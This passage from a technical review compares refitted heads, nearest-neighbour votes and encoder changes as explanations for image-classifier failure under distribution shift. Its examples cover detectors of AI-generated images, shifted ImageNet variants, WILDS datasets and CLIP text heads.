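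A refitted head can find class information even when it is very small compared with everything else in the embedding. In the cow example, scaling up the background feature changes an image's neighbours but not the predictions of a refitted least-squares head. If the feature is scaled up 100 times and there are 1,000 target images, an image's 20 nearest neighbours are those with the most similar backgrounds, and their label agreement is close to chance. Only the refit shows that the embedding still separates the animals. It also shows that one linear rule works across the whole target set, which high agreement within many small clusters doesn't establish.

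Nearest neighbours can identify an image's class even when a refitted linear head can't. For example, suppose cows form two tight clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and camels form two at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all of equal size. Every image's neighbours share its label, but no straight line classifies more than 75% of the images correctly. Neighbour agreement also gives each image its own score, so a team can check whether the images that the source head misclassified have neighbours that share their true labels.

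The biggest difference between refitting the head and searching for nearest neighbours is how they use target labels. Refitting trains the classifier on them, so it can't show whether the source labels would have been enough, or whether target cows lie near source cows. Searching among source images can help answer both questions because it uses target labels only for scoring.

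## Evidence from detectors of AI-generated images

New image generators appear constantly, and each one shifts the data away from the images existing detectors were trained on, while the labels "natural" and "synthetic" keep their meaning. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the homophily score, use this task to argue that the head is the main point of failure. Their argument builds on earlier work with frozen CLIP embeddings.

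### A trained detector and frozen CLIP

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examined a detector now known as CNNDetection, a ResNet-50 trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its accuracy was 79% on a test set for GauGAN, another GAN, but 51%, about chance, on a test set for a latent diffusion model. In the latter set, it correctly classified 99.6% of the photographs but only 3% of the generated images. The network had learned to detect traces of GANs and labelled everything else as real.

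Ojha and colleagues then tried an encoder that had not been trained on this task. They embedded the same 720,000 images with a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and used them as a source reference set, labelling each test image by its nearest neighbours in the set. They also fitted a linear head on the same embeddings. This approach became known as UniFD. The table gives averages over 19 test sets, including one from ProGAN itself. Average precision, like AUROC, depends only on how a detector ranks the images.

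| | Accuracy (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection | 64.7 | 81.5 |
| CNNDetection, best threshold for each test set | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| CLIP, encoder and head trained together | 60.6 | 73.4 |
| Frozen CLIP, nine nearest neighbours | 84.3 | 90.1 |
| Frozen CLIP, linear head | 81.4 | 93.4 |

Training the CLIP encoder on ProGAN images gave much worse results than leaving it frozen, so the encoder was part of the problem. The threshold also contributed, since choosing it with the test labels raised CNNDetection's accuracy by almost 12 points.

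The threshold also explains why the linear head has lower accuracy than the nearest-neighbour classifier but higher average precision. On images from a generator called IMLE, the linear head ranked the images almost perfectly, with an average precision of 99%, but its cut-off was in the wrong place, so its accuracy was only 72%. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a lower average precision of 91% but a higher accuracy of 79%.

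CNNDetection did worse than nearest-neighbour classification even with the best threshold, so Ojha and colleagues concluded that the network lacked features for recognising real images. However, they changed only its threshold. A new head might have used information that the old one did not, and Zhang and colleagues later tested this.

### What FiSeR trained and tested

Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on WildFake, a large collection with many generators and styles, and tested them on four other datasets:

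- Chameleon contains highly realistic synthetic images that are hard for people to recognise.
- AIGIBench includes natural and synthetic images from social media.
- Community Forensics covers 4,803 generators.
- GenImage pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators.

Most existing detectors did well on WildFake and much worse on AIGIBench and Chameleon, but two-dimensional plots of their intermediate embeddings still showed natural and synthetic images partly separated. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the classification head had overfitted to quirks of the training data. Their own detector, FiSeR, nevertheless changes the encoder, aiming to make its embeddings more stable under shift.

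FiSeR starts from a pretrained DINOv3 vision transformer and updates all its weights with a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. For each image in a batch, let a be its average cosine similarity to the images with the same label, and let b_j be its similarity to the j-th image with a different label. Training raises the fraction

exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + Σ_j exp(b_j/τ))

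where τ is 0.07. If a is 0.5 and the only image with a different label has a similarity of 0.4, the fraction is 0.81. Lowering that similarity to 0.3 raises it to 0.95.

The loss applies this at two levels. The coarse level labels images as "natural" or "synthetic". The fine level uses only synthetic images and labels each by the generator that made it. The encoder therefore has to separate images from different generators, as well as synthetic images from photographs. After training, a k-NN vote among the WildFake training images replaces the head.

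FiSeR reached an AUROC of 98.00 on AIGIBench and 96.35 on Chameleon (chance is 50). The best of the 16 existing detectors on average was DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. It scored 71.11 on AIGIBench and 81.35 on Chameleon. Removing the fine level of FiSeR's loss lowered its Chameleon score to 90.08, and removing the coarse level lowered it to 88.00.

Zhang and colleagues report that FiSeR has an average cross-domain gain of 10.22 points over DIRE. That figure matches an average that includes WildFake, on which both detectors score nearly 100. On the four shifted datasets alone, FiSeR averages 97.8 and DIRE 85.0, a gain of about 12.8 points.

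The result depends on the training data, though. When Zhang and colleagues trained on Community Forensics instead, FiSeR scored 79.73 on WildFake, lower than eight of the 12 existing detectors compared. FiSeR still had the best average over all five datasets.

### Refitting with 20 labelled images

To test whether the head was at fault, Zhang and colleagues froze each detector trained on WildFake and fitted a new head on 10 natural and 10 synthetic images from the target dataset. The new head was a support vector machine (SVM) that can draw curved boundaries. These are the AUROCs on Chameleon for three of the detectors, with the refitted scores averaged over five random draws of the 20 images:

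| Detector | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 63.65 | 92.38 |
| CLIP, encoder and head trained together | 60.81 | 85.39 |
| UniFD, frozen CLIP with a linear head | 62.66 | 97.75 |

Refitting 12 existing detectors raised their AUROC by an average of 17.41 points on Chameleon and 10.64 on AIGIBench. On Community Forensics the average gain was only about 4 points, and four of the 12 detectors got worse. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so a poor threshold can't explain the gains.

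The refit also raised CNNDetection's AUROC on AIGIBench from 54.36 to 85.77, so the network contained information that its original head didn't use. This version was trained on images from WildFake's many generators, so the result doesn't directly refute what Ojha and colleagues concluded about the version trained on ProGAN. It does show that tuning the threshold is too weak a test of what a network has learned.

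However, these comparisons change the layer as well as the head. For each detector, Zhang and colleagues chose the intermediate layer with the best AUROC on the target data, whereas the original head uses the network's final features. If a late layer had discarded the useful information, a new head fitted to an earlier layer would still succeed, but the encoder would be partly at fault. Picking the best layer also inflates the result slightly, as with the homophily score. It would be cleaner to fit the new head to the same final features the original head uses.

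The gains aren't specific to domain shift either. When UniFD's head was trained on Community Forensics, it scored 71.57 on that dataset's test images, and the refit raised the score to 96.68. This 25-point gain can't come from a change of dataset. It may come from the choice of layer, the curved boundary or differences between the dataset's training and test images.

On AIGIBench, a new linear head trained on 10 labelled images per class scored 59.07, with a standard deviation of 12.09 across the five draws, while the original ResNet-50 head scored 69.70. This is a clear exception to Zhang and colleagues' statement that all methods improved consistently and significantly with different kinds of head. With the same number of labels, a k-NN vote scored 74.13 and the SVM 77.53, so the embedding contained class information that a linear head trained on 20 images could not reliably use. For CNNDetection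 the order was reversed, with 90.83 for the linear head and 71.57 for k-NN. Results from a single kind of head are therefore weak evidence of what an embedding contains when there are this few labels.

### Three measurements of CLIP

Zhang and colleagues' results include three measurements of CLIP's image embeddings on Chameleon. They look like steps on a single scale, but they aren't:

| Measurement | Labels used | Score | Chance level |
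|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of UniFD's linear head | WildFake | 62.66 | 50 |
| AUROC of a k-NN vote with pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14 | WildFake | 79.07 | 50 |
| Homophily score of UniFD's encoder | Chameleon | 98.06 | 0 |

Rescaling the AUROCs so that chance is 0 gives about 25 and 58, but these values still measure ranking rather than the share of neighbours with the same label. If the two classes were equally common, a homophily score of 98.06 would mean that about 99% of an image's neighbours shared its label.

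The encoders and layers may not match either. Ojha and colleagues' original UniFD used CLIP ViT-L/14, so all three rows probably come from the same pretrained model. But Zhang and colleagues don't name the version of CLIP in their UniFD, or the layer used for the 79.07. The homophily score comes from whichever layer scored highest. It is identical after training on WildFake and on Community Forensics, as expected for a frozen encoder.

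If the embeddings match, the gap between 62.66 and 79.07 is good evidence against UniFD's head, because both classifiers used only WildFake labels. But the gap between the k-NN vote and the homophily score suggests that natural images in Chameleon lie close to each other but often not to natural images in WildFake, so any head trained on WildFake may classify them poorly.

The linear head doesn't show the same weakness on AIGIBench, where UniFD's head scored 86.67, slightly better than the 84.91 from a k-NN vote among source neighbours with pretrained CLIP. Target neighbours were again highly informative, with a homophily score of 92.14.

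### What homophily predicts

Zhang and colleagues compared each detector's homophily score with its AUROC after an SVM was refit on 20 labelled images per class. The Pearson correlation was 0.942 and the rank correlation was 0.939. They propose homophily as a stable substitute for few-shot tests, whose results vary with the images drawn.

The correlation is somewhat expected, because both quantities use target labels and describe how well the target classes separate in a detector's best layer. It supports homophily as a measure of separability, but it doesn't establish that the original head caused the failure, because neither quantity depends on that head.

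Homophily is a much weaker guide to how a detector performs without target labels. The following rank correlations use the published scores of the 12 existing detectors trained on WildFake:

| Homophily compared with | Chameleon | AIGIBench | Community Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC after the refit | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the original head | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

These values are rough because there are only 12 detectors, but on Chameleon the homophily score barely predicts which detector works best as trained. UniFD has the highest score, above FiSeR's 95.50, yet its original head is nearly useless there. The score would therefore badly mislead someone choosing a detector to use without any new labels. It could help someone with 40 labelled images choose an encoder to refit, although computing the score reliably would take many more labels than that.

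### How much the encoder matters

Zhang and colleagues' results show that the encoder, not only the head, limits detection. They classified images by a k-NN vote among WildFake images, using five pretrained encoders, first frozen and then trained with FiSeR's loss. Training raised AUROC by 5 to 21 points on AIGIBench and by 6 to 16 on Chameleon. For DINOv3 ViT-L/16, the Chameleon score rose from 85.42 to 96.35. The classification rule and the labels stayed the same, so these gains came from the encoder.

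Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, left the encoders frozen and swapped one for another. They fitted every linear head on the same source data, GenImage's photographs and images from the generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. Accuracy on Chameleon, averaged over the two classes, was:

| Older encoder | Accuracy (%) | Newer encoder | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (UniFD) | 60.2 | Perception Encoder | 95.9 |
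| MetaCLIP | 64.4 | MetaCLIP 2 | 93.0 |
| DINOv2 | 60.8 | DINOv3 | 91.4 |

A linear head trained on images from one generator can work well on Chameleon if the encoder is good enough. Across four datasets of images collected online, the DINOv3 head averaged 94.0%, compared with 85.0% for the best specialised detector.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the newer encoders do better because their pretraining data contain more generated images. They used the image-text encoders to compare synthetic images with a list of short descriptions. For the synthetic images in Chameleon, the closest description was "modern design" with the original CLIP and "AI generated" with Perception Encoder. This suggests that the newer encoder learned the concept of AI-generated images from captions.

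DINOv3 was trained without captions, so Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of it with the same architecture, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. A linear head on the satellite version correctly classified 94.8% of Chameleon's natural images but only 12.1% of the synthetic ones. They conclude that detection depends entirely on having generated images in the pretraining data. But the satellite data also lacked ordinary photographs of people, rooms or streets. A fairer comparison would use web images with the generated ones removed, which would be expensive at this scale.

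They also found that adapting the encoder made detection worse. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to an encoder's weights, on the Stable Diffusion v1.4 data. The larger LoRA setting lowered Chameleon accuracy from 95.9% to 63.5% for Perception Encoder and from 91.4% to 71.8% for DINOv3. By contrast, FiSeR improved every encoder by training it. The most likely reason for the difference is that FiSeR trained encoders to tell many generators apart, while an encoder trained on one generator can succeed by learning that generator's particular traces. Ojha and colleagues' CLIP encoder also got worse after training on one generator. The losses and evaluation measures differed too, so the number of generators may not be the only cause.

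### Better heads without target labels

Refitting does not show whether the source data could have produced a better head. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that it could for two encoders. Linear heads trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 images averaged 84.8% on nine sets of online images with Perception Encoder and 94.3% with DINOv3. Yet Perception Encoder's frozen embeddings of the online images seemed to separate the classes better. When the researchers projected the embeddings onto the direction that best divided the classes, the natural and synthetic scores overlapped by 1.1% for Perception Encoder and 9.0% for DINOv3.

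That projection uses target labels, so it resembles a refitted linear head more than a neighbour test. Cai and colleagues also show a two-dimensional plot in which the classes form clearer local groups, but they don't report neighbour label agreement.

Their remedy changes only how the head is trained. An ordinary linear head starts from random weights. Theirs starts from CLIP-style text embeddings of "AI generated" and "a real photo", and then trains on the same source images with a smaller learning rate. Accuracy on the online images was:

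| | Perception Encoder | MoEViE |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, usual learning rate | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| Random start, smaller learning rate | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Text start, no training | 86.5 | 91.6 |
| Text start, smaller learning rate | 92.9 | 98.5 |

MoEViE is another image-text encoder. At the same learning rate, initialising the head from text was 8.6 and 10.6 points better than initialising it randomly. This is stronger evidence against the usual head than a refit with target labels, because the encoder and source images stayed the same and training used no target labels.

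The starting weights matter because Cai and colleagues trained for only two passes over the data, so the head stays fairly close to where it began. Longer training should make the starting point matter little, because fitting a linear head is a convex problem and training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, as *SSAFE* (2026) notes of its own head on Perception Encoder. When Cai and colleagues swapped the two descriptions, the Perception Encoder head still scored only 38.7% on online images after training on correctly labelled source images. Evidently, many heads perform acceptably on the source data, and starting from the text descriptions favours one that also works on other data.

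The text start helps only if the encoder already links generated images with the right words. SigLIP 2's average score across online and standard benchmarks stayed at 86.8% with the text start, while the score of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell from 69.2% to 61.3%. Both encoders were trained on older web data, and neither ranked "AI generated" as the best description of Chameleon's synthetic images.

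Cai and colleagues also tried a head that used only the description "AI generated". With Perception Encoder, raising the head's threshold from 0.040 to 0.075 increased accuracy on online images from 77.1% to 96.6% but lowered it on standard benchmarks from 95.1% to 87.7%. No single threshold correction suited both kinds of target data.

### File formats and image sources

Natural and synthetic images often reach a dataset by different routes, and neighbours may share a label only because the encoder recognises the route.

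File format is the best-documented example. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves traces in the pixels. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage learn from differences in compression and image size. Removing those differences improved two networks' performance on unseen generators by more than 11 percentage points. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) similarly reports that in several datasets, all the natural images are JPEGs and the synthetic ones are in lossless formats.

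*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an extreme case in a collection of real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN. All the real images shared one JPEG quantisation table, which sets how coarsely the format rounds image detail, and all the synthetic images shared another. A program could therefore separate the classes perfectly by reading only the file headers. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on this collection, but according to the paper, it is unknown how much of that came from compression.

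Such a difference could act as a shortcut in the target data and raise both the homophily score and the refitted head's score. It could also hurt a source-trained head if the usual pattern reversed, for example if synthetic images from social media were more heavily compressed than the photographs. On Chameleon, the CLIP detector trained end to end on WildFake found only 0.36% of synthetic images at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of natural ones. Random scores would have found 5%. Some cue was therefore misleading the detector badly, though compression is only one candidate.

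Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested the effect of format by saving each of 1,500 GenImage images again as a high-quality JPEG. The overall AUROCs of the detectors they tested changed by at most 0.010, although the apparent effect of further compression changed more. This is reassuring for those detectors, which don't train on labelled examples, but a refitted head does and could therefore learn to associate JPEG with real images. Saving a photograph again also doesn't erase the traces of its earlier compression.

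In one test, they embedded each image with DINOv2 and measured its average distance to the five nearest of 1,000 separate photographs, expecting synthetic images to lie further away. The AUROC was only 0.568. The reference set contained no synthetic images, so the test doesn't measure label agreement. A synthetic image can be as close to photographs as other photographs are and still be closer to other synthetic images.

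There is also evidence that frozen encoders detect more than file format. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear head on MetaCLIP 2 using GenImage. It averaged 94.5% on the part of AIGI-Now, a benchmark of newer generators, in which natural and synthetic images have strictly matched formats. FiSeR's AUROC on Chameleon and AIGIBench also stayed high when Zhang and colleagues compressed the test images, while the AUROCs of three other detectors fell more. Zhang and colleagues don't report homophily scores or refits on compressed images, so these results don't settle what UniFD's 98.06 on Chameleon reflects.

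AIGIBench's natural images come from three sources and form three separate clusters in a plot of FiSeR's embeddings. A natural image may therefore have natural neighbours simply because they come from the same source. A stricter test would put all images in the same format and size, match natural and synthetic images by subject, and exclude neighbours from the query's own source. If agreement remained high, it would be much better evidence that the encoder recognises generated images.

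## Evidence from object recognition and CLIP

Several heads trained to detect generated images, a two-label task, did little better than chance on Chameleon. Object-recognition heads rarely fail that badly. The DINOv3 head trained on ImageNet photographs still classified 71% of drawings correctly, with 1,000 possible classes. If the head were also the main weakness in object recognition, a vote among the nearest source images should lose less accuracy under shift than the head does.

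### Shifted versions of ImageNet

*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) built a k-NN classifier from a frozen DINOv2 encoder (ViT-L/14) and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The i-th nearest neighbour's vote has weight 1/(2 + i), so more distant neighbours count for less. On ImageNet's validation set, the nearest neighbour had the correct label for 81.1% of images and the weighted vote was correct for 83.6%, compared with 86.3% for a linear head.

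They then tested the vote on four datasets that share ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network misclassified, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The falls in the table are relative to the results on the validation photographs.

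| | Linear head (%) | Vote (%) | Fall of the head | Fall of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 71.3 | 58.8 | 15.0 | 24.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4 | 62.8 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.3 | 61.5 | 27.0 | 22.1 |

The nearest-neighbour vote loses nine or ten points more than the head on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, about the same on ImageNet-V2, and five points less on ImageNet-Sketch. Only the ImageNet-Sketch result fits the idea that the head is the weak part.

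However, the two large gaps may be partly artificial. Geirhos and colleagues took the linear scores from the DINOv2 paper instead of fitting the heads themselves. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and researchers often let a classifier choose among just those 200. If the published scores used that easier rule and the vote did not, the comparison favours the head. This difference would also help explain why ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch give opposite results although both consist largely of artwork. ImageNet-Sketch uses all 1,000 classes, so the easier rule doesn't apply to it.

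Total accuracies also put only loose limits on how often the vote is right when the head is wrong. On ImageNet-Sketch, the vote's accuracy is 2.2 percentage points higher than the head's, so the vote must be right and the head wrong on at least 2.2% of the drawings. The share could be as high as 40.7%, which is every drawing the head misses. On ImageNet-A, judging from the totals alone, the share could be zero. Counting how often each classifier is right when the other is wrong would give the exact share, and it needs no new training.

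Some neighbours may be reasonable matches even when their labels differ from the image's own. Geirhos and colleagues looked at misclassified pictures from ImageNet-A, including one that the dataset labels as a teddy bear but the nearest-neighbour vote classified as a type of fence. The neighbours looked sensible to them, and they suspect the dataset's labels more than the encoder. When a photograph contains two objects but its label names only one, its neighbours can match the other.

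A single neighbour can also be unreliable evidence. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which moving an image by one pixel changes its nearest neighbour under both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. In one test, the 1,024 possible crops of one photograph had four different nearest neighbours between them among the training images. Those neighbours still resembled the photograph, so the label may often stay the same, but averaging over several neighbours is safer.

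### A larger reference set

Geirhos and colleagues also kept the same encoder but added a large part of JFT-3B to the images searched for neighbours. JFT-3B is a private collection of about three billion images, which a very large classifier had labelled. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 73.7% on ImageNet-R and from 61.5% to 68.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, but only by about two points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2.

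Since the encoder was the same, some of the original loss on artwork came from the reference set, probably because a web collection contains many drawings and cartoons while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. The problem was more severe for the cow on sand, whose source data contained no similar images. More photographs would help less with ImageNet-A, whose images are difficult for other reasons.

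Searching the larger collection nearly matches the linear head on ImageNet-R and beats it by almost nine points on ImageNet-Sketch. This linear head was trained only on ImageNet's labels, so the result isn't evidence against linear heads in general. A fair comparison would fit a linear head on the same enlarged, automatically labelled collection.

In another experiment, Geirhos and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that accepts images and text, the query image along with its 50 nearest ImageNet photographs and their labels. Gemini classified 88.5% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 69.6% when given only the query. On ImageNet-Sketch, its accuracy with the neighbours was 72.5%, 11 points above the neighbour vote. The neighbour lists therefore probably contain information that the vote does not use, though some of the gain must come from Gemini's own ability to recognise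 drawings.

Nearest-neighbour voting has a clearer advantage when the target data contain new classes, which an existing linear head can't predict. Geirhos and colleagues added labelled images of 64 classes that ImageNet lacks. Voting classified about 87% of new images from those classes correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Choosing an encoder

A k-NN score can be useful for choosing an encoder even when a linear head is the better classifier. Marks and colleagues ranked 26 encoders, all pretrained on ImageNet, by several tests on ImageNet and by tests on 11 other datasets. On ImageNet, the linear-probe and k-NN rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99 after normalising the embeddings. The linear-probe ranking's correlation with the rankings on the other datasets was 0.85, averaged over datasets and types of test, and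 the k-NN ranking's was 0.84.

How well ImageNet rankings predicted rankings on new data depended on the kind of shift. For datasets with mostly new classes, the k-NN ranking on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.96 with the k-NN ranking on the new data, compared with 0.62 for a ranking by accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network. All the ImageNet tests predicted rankings less well when the classes were familiar but the style was new.

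To test an encoder on new classes, Marks and colleagues had to use labels from the new dataset, so each of those scores describes a target reference set or a refitted head. These correlations therefore don't measure the failure of a source head. They also reflect the encoders' ranking rather than their accuracy, which fell a long way on some datasets where the ranking barely changed.

### Wildlife cameras and tumour patches

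WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Its iWildCam dataset has pictures from wildlife cameras, with target data from new cameras, and its Camelyon dataset has tissue patches, with target data from a new hospital. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compares three heads trained with limited labels on a frozen self-supervised encoder, MSN ViT-S/16.

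One of the three heads resembles k-NN in that it relies on distances and has no weights to fit. It averages the embeddings of each class and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. The other two are logistic regression and a linear head that scores by cosine similarity. The table shows percent accuracy on source data, then on target data, averaged over several training set sizes. These ranged from one to about 13 images per class on ImageNet, and from 1,500 to 15,000 on Camelyon.

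| | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 59.0 → 21.5 | 26.4 → 20.0 | 73.9 → 69.7 |
| Nearest class average | 57.5 → 20.5 | 24.3 → 20.7 | 81.1 → 70.3 |
| Linear head, cosine scores | 48.6 → 21.1 | 17.7 → 14.6 | 83.6 → 75.7 |

Under distribution shift on iWildCam, the nearest-average head loses 3.6 points and logistic regression loses 6.4. On Camelyon, the nearest-average head loses more, 10.8 points against 4.1, but is still slightly more accurate after the shift. Logistic regression loses little there because it was already poor on the source data, so the size of the drop is a bad way to compare heads that differ in source accuracy.

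On the shifted versions of ImageNet, all three heads have accuracies within about one point of each other, although their source accuracies differ by up to ten points. This suggests that the encoder or the small number of labels limits target accuracy, rather than the choice of head. However, a class average is cruder than k-NN because it can fail on a class that forms two separate clusters.

### Class names as a head

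CLIP's text head assigns each image to the class with the closest text embedding. This is a nearest-neighbour rule with one reference point per class, computed from a sentence rather than an image. If the sentence's embedding is in the wrong place, the head fails even when the image embeddings are well grouped by class.

Singh and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on Camelyon, using "a photo of a normal patch" and "a photo of a tumor patch" as the text head. Accuracy was at chance, with 50% on the source hospitals and 52% on the new one. Trained heads on the same frozen encoder averaged 85% and 77%. The embeddings clearly contain information that distinguishes tumours from normal tissue, but classifying with these two prompts doesn't recover it.

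Text heads do much better on subjects that people often describe in captions. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP's text head was 10.8 points more accurate than an MSN encoder of similar design with a head trained on all of ImageNet. Against MSN encoders fine-tuned on the full training data, it was 23.2 points less accurate on iWildCam and 28.5 points less accurate on Camelyon. Both the encoder and the head differ in these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence about the text head than the Camelyon test is.

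Images and texts also occupy separate regions of CLIP's embedding space, and the distance between these regions is called the modality gap. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap exists before training, because two randomly initialised encoders produce vectors in different narrow cones, and that the contrastive loss preserves it.

An invented example shows how a text head can fail while the image neighbours are right, and how this relates to the gap between image and text embeddings. Suppose that the content of an embedding is a direction in a plane. Photographs of huskies point to about 40° and photographs of malamutes, a similar breed of sled dog, to about 50°, all within a degree or two. The text for "husky" points to 48° and the text for "malamute" to 70°. The text head draws its boundary halfway between the texts, at 59°, so it labels every photograph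 of either breed "husky", even though the nearest neighbours of a malamute photograph are other malamute photographs.

Now scale the content to length √0.7 and add a third coordinate, which is √0.3 for images and −√0.3 for texts. The cosine similarity of a malamute at 50° is

- 0.7 cos 2° − 0.3 = 0.400 with the text "husky"
- 0.7 cos 20° − 0.3 = 0.358 with the text "malamute"
- 0.7 cos 10° + 0.3 = 0.989 with a typical photograph of a husky.

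The gap lowers both text scores by the same 0.3, so it doesn't cause the error. Shifting the two texts to 40° and 50° would remove the error without changing the gap. But because of the gap, a photograph of the wrong breed scores far higher than the right text, so searching a combined list of images and texts for the nearest item would be a mistake.

In real embeddings, image similarities can also reveal some of a text head's errors. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) fitted a Gaussian to the image embeddings of each class, then checked whether an image looked typical of the class the text head had chosen. Combining this check with the text head's confidence separated right from wrong predictions better than earlier methods on ImageNet and four other datasets, for both CLIP and SigLIP. In these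 main tests, the labelled images and the test images came from the same dataset, so the result concerns bad text heads more than shifted data.

### Groups that a text head misses

A text head can have high average accuracy and still misclassify nearly every image in one group. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks that divide each class into groups. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder on the Living-17 benchmark, the text head classified 86.7% of all images correctly but only 6.0% of the worst group, a gap of 80.7 points. That is the largest gap in the paper's summary, though the results for the larger ViT-L/14 encoder include a gap of 82.6 points.

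The groups are combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, and of hair colour and sex in CelebA. In Living-17 they are narrower types within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". In CIFAR-10.02 they are the two sources of the images, which cover the same ten classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for heads on the frozen ViT-L/14 encoder.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
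|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text head | 25.7 | 62.1 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Text head that names the groups | 27.4 | 72.4 | 48.0 | – |
| Linear head | 65.9 | 28.3 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Ordinary adapter | 78.4 | 36.7 | 82.8 | 87.0 |
| Contrastive adapter | 86.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 82.2 |

Living-17 provides the strongest evidence against the text head. Naming the narrower types in the prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 4% to 48% without any labelled images, so the original wording caused much of the low accuracy. A linear head trained on labelled images reached 84%.

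The result was the opposite on CelebA, where the linear head did much worse than the text head on the worst group. The training data for blond hair include 22,880 pictures in the larger group and 1,387 in the smaller, so a head trained on them can fit them well overall while fitting the smaller group poorly. The text head was not trained on these data. A linear head can have the same problem on Waterbirds, where it lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9% with the ResNet-50 encoder.

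The adapters transform the frozen image embedding before the comparison with the class names. Ordinary training moves each image towards the text for its class. Zhang and Ré added a contrastive loss that works on images directly:

1. Take an image that the text head misclassifies.
2. Pull it towards images of the same class that the text head gets right.
3. Push it away from the nearest images of other classes.

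With the ResNet-50 encoder, these adapters improved worst-group accuracy over the text head by 8.5 to 56.0 points across all nine benchmarks. They have at most about 1% as many weights as the encoder. The method doesn't need group labels for training, but Zhang and Ré used them on validation data to choose the settings.

Like the success of a refitted head, this success doesn't show whether images in the neglected groups already had the right neighbours. Zhang and Ré attribute the failures to groups of the same class lying far apart, and found that worst-group accuracy was higher when these groups were more similar. But images in a neglected group could still have the right neighbours if the group formed its own cluster, which average distances between groups can't show.

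### Can image neighbours in CLIP be trusted?

CLIP's training compares images with texts but never with other images. If the embeddings of two photographs each lie 30° from that of the caption "a dog", they can be anywhere from 0° to 60° apart without changing the loss for that caption. Mistretta and colleagues argue that this training makes CLIP's image-to-image similarities unreliable, and that Geirhos and colleagues overlook the problem when they use them in a k-NN classifier.

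To test the idea, they turned each query image into a text vector by searching for an artificial word that, placed after "a photo of", made the text encoder's output as similar as possible to the image's embedding. They then used this output to retrieve images of the same class. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 if every image of the right class ranks above all others.

Converting images into artificial words raised the average image-search score over 15 datasets from 52.0 to 55.3 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 55.5 to 58.3 for SigLIP. The artificial word contains no new information about the image, so the gain must come from how the comparison works. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.4% for CLIP and from 75.1% to 66.3% for SigLIP when the same vectors replaced the image embeddings in zero-shot classification, which normally compares images with texts. The conversion made almost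 no difference to image search for SLIP, a model whose training also compares images with each other.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the argument and the interpretation of the experiments. An image's similarity to one caption doesn't determine its embedding, but its similarities to enough captions do. For unit vectors in two dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 with the caption (1, 0) allows the image to be (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8), and a similarity of 0.8 with the caption (0, 1) leaves only the first. In d dimensions, exact similarities with d linearly independent captions determine every image embedding, and therefore every similarity between images.

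This shows that image similarities are not arbitrary, but they may still be inaccurate. When text embeddings are close together, small errors in image-text similarity can cause much larger errors in the recovered image embedding. With two texts 5° apart, an error of 0.01 in one similarity can move the recovered embedding by 0.01 / sin 5°, or about 0.11. Since CLIP's text embeddings occupy a narrow cone, training could get the image-text similarities nearly right and still leave the positions of the image embeddings loosely constrained.

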